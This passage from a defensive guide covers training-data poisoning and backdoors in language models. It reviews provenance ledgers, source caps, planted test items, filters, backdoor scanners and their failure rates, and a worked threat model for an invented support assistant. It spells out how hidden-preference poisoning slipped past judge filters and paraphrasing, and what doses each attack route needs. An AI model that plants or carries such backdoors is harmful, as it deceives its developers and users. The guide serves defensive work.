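A provenance record shows where each item came from and who has changed it since. *AI Data Security* (2025), a notice from the NSA and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends an add-only ledger in which whoever revises the data signs the revision. The ledger exposes unrecorded edits and links a bad item to everything else from the same person. It requires storage and careful management of the signing keys. It helps little with web comments, because the record contains a page address and a date but not the author's identity. It can also mislead an investigator if the attacker used an employee's stolen login.

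Caps limit how much any one website, contractor, vendor or account can supply. Some attacks seem to depend on the number of poisoned items and others on their share of the data, so a cap should limit both. A 1% cap on 2.1 million fine-tuning examples would still let one source supply 21,000, and a few dozen poisoned examples were enough for an attack to succeed in some of the fine-tuning experiments. Like the account limits discussed earlier, caps exclude some good data and fail against a person who controls many sources.

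Versioned data lets a developer retrain without a suspect source and see whether the unwanted behaviour disappears. Two training runs differ slightly even on the same data, so the developer should also train a comparison model with an equally large random sample of other data removed instead. Retraining costs much more than storing old versions, so it is realistic for fine-tuning and weekly updates but rarely for pretraining a large model.

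A developer can reduce the retraining needed to remove a source by adding the least trusted sources late in training and keeping a checkpoint from just before. Removing one of those sources then means repeating only the last stage. But poison added late is followed by less clean training that could weaken it. Retraining also fails to remove a source completely if its influence survives elsewhere, such as in a quality classifier trained on it or in synthetic data from an earlier model that learned from it.

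Planted test items measure whether poison would get through. The developer inserts harmless, marked items at the point where an outsider's data enters and counts how many reach the final files. If k of m items arrive, the estimated inclusion probability is k/m. If none arrive, the probability could still be above zero, and its 95% upper limit is:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

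If none of 300 test items gets through, the true rate is probably below 1%. That is reassuring if an attacker can send 100 items, but someone who can send 100,000 might still get nearly 1,000 through. The test takes little effort, but the developer should remove the items before training, and the people who run the filters shouldn't know which items to look for. It covers only poison that resembles the test items. For data from other people's websites, the developer should plant the items in stored copies, as Graf and colleagues did.

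### Filtering and paraphrasing

Filters and rewriting are popular because they work before training and need no information about who wrote the data. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, rewriting removed about 99% of gibberish backdoors but left most plain claims intact. Scanners that look for odd text have a similar weakness. In tests on a model that handles images and text, *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) found that the best scanner flagged 70% of prompts whose trigger used look-alike characters, but only 4% to 6% of those whose trigger was an inserted word.

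In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested poison that had no odd characters and no visible claim. In a variant of subliminal learning, they instructed one model to love a subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary prompts briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or that a judge model rated as favourable to it. One remaining answer explained an API as "A software intermediary."

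The researchers fine-tuned other models on these answers and asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, country or leader. Models trained on the poisoned data often named the attacker's subject, while models trained on clean data almost never did.

The filters were reasonable, since a word-frequency check and a judge model both flagged every poisoned example in an ordinary backdoor dataset with a conspicuous trigger word. On the new poison, neither flagged more than 6% of the examples, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. The basic versions flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, so they barely distinguished the poison from clean examples.

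The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini, one of the trained models, named the attacker's subject after different treatments of the data. The comparison is removing 10% of the examples at random.

| Subject | 10% removed at random | Filtered by a judge that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
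| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Paraphrasing cut the effect by at least half for three of the four subjects in this model, so Draganov and colleagues understate its benefit when they describe even the strongest defences as producing only marginal reductions. But a strong preference remained in every case, and the rate for the United Kingdom went up. In the larger GPT-4.1, paraphrasing lowered the rates for Catholicism and Reagan by only 20 points each.

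For a threat model, this attack's main limitation is the access it needs. In most of the experiments, the attacker supplied the whole dataset, as might a vendor or an employee who can edit the instructions of a model that generates training data. When the researchers mixed poisoned and clean examples, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The effect therefore depended on the poisoned share of the data, so capping the share from any one supplier should weaken it. Generating the data with a different base model is not a reliable safeguard, because the preference passed from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers did not test whether people reading the data would notice a pattern.

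Filters are worth running because they take little effort to run and remove carelessly made poison. But their results don't justify dropping caps or provenance records for a supplier who writes a large part of the data.

### Looking for backdoors in the finished model

A developer who has only the finished model can search it for signs of a backdoor. The US research programme TrojAI worked on this problem for several years, and its teams settled on two main methods, according to the programme's final report by Reese and colleagues. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast, but works best on small models when known clean models are available for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to an input that causes it. It takes much more computing power, but handled larger models better.

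The programme gave each detector a score, where 1.0 means it ranks every poisoned model above every clean one and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Four teams reached 1.0 on a set of language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case the score fell to about 0.5. Detectors for an earlier set of question-answering models typically lost less than 0.05 on weaker backdoors.

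Weak backdoors still matter, because an agent that handles thousands of requests gives even a rarely working trigger many chances.

False alarms were also a persistent problem. Clean models learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and these can look like planted triggers. The detectors also tended to overfit to the models their teams had used to build them. Reese and colleagues list models with more than 7 billion parameters among the areas the programme covered only partly or not at all, and they call completely removing a known backdoor an unsolved problem.

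Later work gives mixed evidence on Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, which samples text from a model in the hope that it has memorised some of the poison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor.

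Scanners that look for triggers can also miss poisoning that has no explicit trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a published scanner on 18 models whose poison changed their behaviour on a whole task, without an explicit trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content. A person reading that text might have noticed something the scanner's score did not reflect.

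In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assumed a more realistic defender, who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The most successful method added each of about 24,000 candidate words or word fragments to test prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases.

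A real search would do worse than this, because the researchers had put the trigger in the candidate list and tried it in the position used in training. A defender who had to test every pair of the same 24,000 candidates would have 576 million combinations to try. In some models, random words worked nearly as well as the trigger, and in one safety classifier 97% of random words changed the answer. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a model is suspicious anyway, so a defender could reject it without finding the trigger.

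Ordinary tests can help if the developer can compare the model with a clean one trained the same way. Average scores on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean model's, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, moved by up to 10% for some attacks. The defender in the study doesn't have a clean model, but a developer with versioned data can train one.

Draganov and colleagues also questioned their poisoned models directly. A judge model flagged every test of models with the ordinary preference as suspicious, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. Questioning was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

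Even a good detector needs careful interpretation. Suppose that one in 100 models has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 88% of these and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. The probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.88}{0.01 \times 0.88 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 15\%$$

A flag from the scanner is a reason to investigate the data, not proof of an attack. A clean result lowers the risk only for the kinds of backdoor the scanner has been tested on.

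### A support assistant, route by route

Suppose a software company builds an assistant that answers customers' questions. The company pretrains a model on filtered web text, fine-tunes it on an open instruction dataset, and then trains it on 20,000 comparisons of answers, made by 40 contractors. Every week it retrains the assistant on 50,000 chats that customers have rated. These figures and the assumptions that follow are invented.

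| Label | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A | The web text contains 100 billion tokens. One person's program can post 10,000 comments before the crawl, and 4% survive the filters. |
| B | The instruction dataset has 100,000 examples. Each account may submit 100, reviewers accept half, and the attacker has one account. |
| C | Each contractor supplies 500 comparisons, or 2.5% of the total, and writes the prompts as well as ranking the answers. |
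| D | The company uses RLHF, with a separate reward model. |
| E | One person can run 200 free accounts. Each rates five chats a week, and every rating goes into training. |
| F | Two data engineers can edit any stored file after the last check. |
| G | Doses from published experiments carry over to this model. |

Under assumption E, the 200 accounts supply 1,000 rated chats, or 2% of a week's data. The doses for the outside routes come from experiments described earlier: Graf and colleagues' on brand claims, Wan and colleagues' on a James Bond trigger, Rando and Tramèr's on harmful answers, and Hillel and colleagues' on insecure code.

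| Route | Items one person can place | Needed if count matters | Needed if share matters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Any number | Any of the figures below | Any of the figures below | Above 1 |
| Rated chats | 1,000 | 200 | 5,000 | 0.2 to 5 |
| Contractor | 500 | 2,130 | 1,000 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Instruction dataset | 50 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.03 to 0.5 |
| Web comments | 400 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.02 to 0.04 |

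Assumption G is the weakest. The experiments planted different behaviours in models of different sizes, so the ratios are good enough to sort the routes but not to predict whether an attack would succeed. For instance, the dose for web comments had a clear effect after pretraining but only a slight one after fine-tuning.

The engineers come first because their access is sufficient under either way of counting and they can undo every other control by editing the files afterwards. The rated chats come second because the range for their ratio includes 1, anybody can open an account, and the attacker can try again every week. The ranges for the contractor and the instruction dataset have the same upper end, but the contractor's lower end is higher.

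The ranking is sensitive to several of the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Changed assumption | New ratio | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| B: the attacker opens 20 accounts with the instruction dataset | 0.5 to 10 | Instruction dataset rises from fourth to second |
| C: one contractor writes each prompt and another ranks the answers | Close to 0 for this attack | Contractor falls from third to last |
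| D: the company uses DPO, which worked with 0.5% poison in one experiment | About 5 if share matters | Contractor rises from third to second |
| E: only paying customers' ratings count, and one person can run 10 accounts | 0.01 to 0.25 | Rated chats fall from second to fourth |

The company controls assumptions C, D and E, so it can use them as defences. Separating the writing of prompts from the ranking takes very little effort and should come first. In this pipeline, switching from RLHF to DPO makes a single contractor's access sufficient for the attack, so whoever makes that decision should consult the threat model, even if the choice seems purely technical.

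Counting only paying customers' ratings would work well, but the company would lose everyone else's opinions. If it instead counts one rating per free account each week, the attacker's 1,000 ratings fall to 200, and the ratio falls to between 0.04 and 1. That is borderline, so the company should also hold ratings from new accounts for review.

Assumption B is harder to deal with, because the dataset's maintainers decide who may open an account. The company should plan for the attacker with 20 accounts. It can pin a reviewed version of the dataset and read every example that mentions its own products, since there are likely to be few. To guard against tampering by the engineers, it can store signed hashes of the approved files where neither engineer can change them, and stop a training run if the files don't match. It can reasonably accept the risk from web comments for now, if it writes down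 why.

Each of these controls needs a test. Staff could rate five chats from each of 60 free test accounts. If more than 60 of the 300 ratings reach the training files, the limit isn't working. One engineer could change a harmless item after approval to see whether the run stops. To test recovery, the company could pick a contractor at random and time how long it takes to remove all 500 of that person's comparisons and retrain.

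### Official guidance and what is binding

The NSA's May 2025 notice is the most detailed official guidance on this subject, and it would support most of the company's choices about stored files. It recommends hashing and signing datasets, including those used for RLHF, and checking the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the data. The notice also advises buyers of models and datasets to ask suppliers to certify that their data is free from known compromised material, though this certification covers only what the supplier has found.

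The notice is less helpful on contributors and users. It applies the same security standards to user feedback as to other training data, but doesn't propose the company's most useful control for its second-ranked route, a limit on how much data one account or contractor may supply. It describes the filtering of web-scale data as a "best-effort endeavor" and advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it properly.

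Some of the notice's advice needs qualification. It suggests trusting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites. That is sensible for pictures but less reliable for text, because a comment-posting program could easily put a false claim on many sites. The notice also advises adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples if there are few of them, but extra clean data did not dilute the attack in the 250-document experiments.

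The notice treats slow changes in performance as a likely sign of natural drift and abrupt ones as a likely sign of an attack. A developer who followed this rule could mistake a gradual attack on the weekly ratings for drift.

None of this is compulsory. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says that federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure "are encouraged to review" the notice. NIST's taxonomy, which is also voluntary, suggests mitigations such as cleaning the training data, using training methods that tolerate some bad data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting finished models. Either document can bind a company that agrees by contract to follow it.

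Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pretrained components, but it doesn't prescribe particular methods. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The example company's assistant answers questions about software, so it would normally not count as high-risk and Article 15 would not apply. Article 15 could apply if the company adapted the assistant to screen job applicants.

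Two publications from 2026 make non-binding recommendations. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to set up a dedicated team or certification body to test models before critical use, and to combine careful data sourcing with provenance checks, runtime filters and monitoring. Hershkovitz, writing for an Israeli think tank, goes further and advises organisations to assume that some poisoning will happen and to plan how they will work if they stop trusting a model. For the support assistant, that could mean keeping a reviewed older version ready and knowing who is allowed to switch to it.

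### Signs of a poor threat model

A reviewer can often recognise a weak threat model without knowing much about the pipeline. If every route is rated "medium", the ratings don't help anyone decide what to protect. If the threat model covers only outsiders, its author probably didn't look at the access settings. Numbers without a source or a label are also a warning sign, because readers can't tell measurements from guesses.

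The document should also give evidence that each control works. An entry such as "We filter the data" should include the share of planted test items that got through. A clean backdoor scan should be listed with the trigger types and model sizes on which the scanner has worked. If the plan for a suspected poisoning is to retrain without the suspect source, someone should have already tried it and recorded how long it took.

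A reviewer can also change one assumption and ask the author how the ranking changes. An author who can't answer probably wrote the list of controls before the threat model. In the example, changing the assumed training method moves a contractor from third place to second. The document should also include a date and the name of the person who will update it, since a pipeline that retrains every week can change a lot in a few months.
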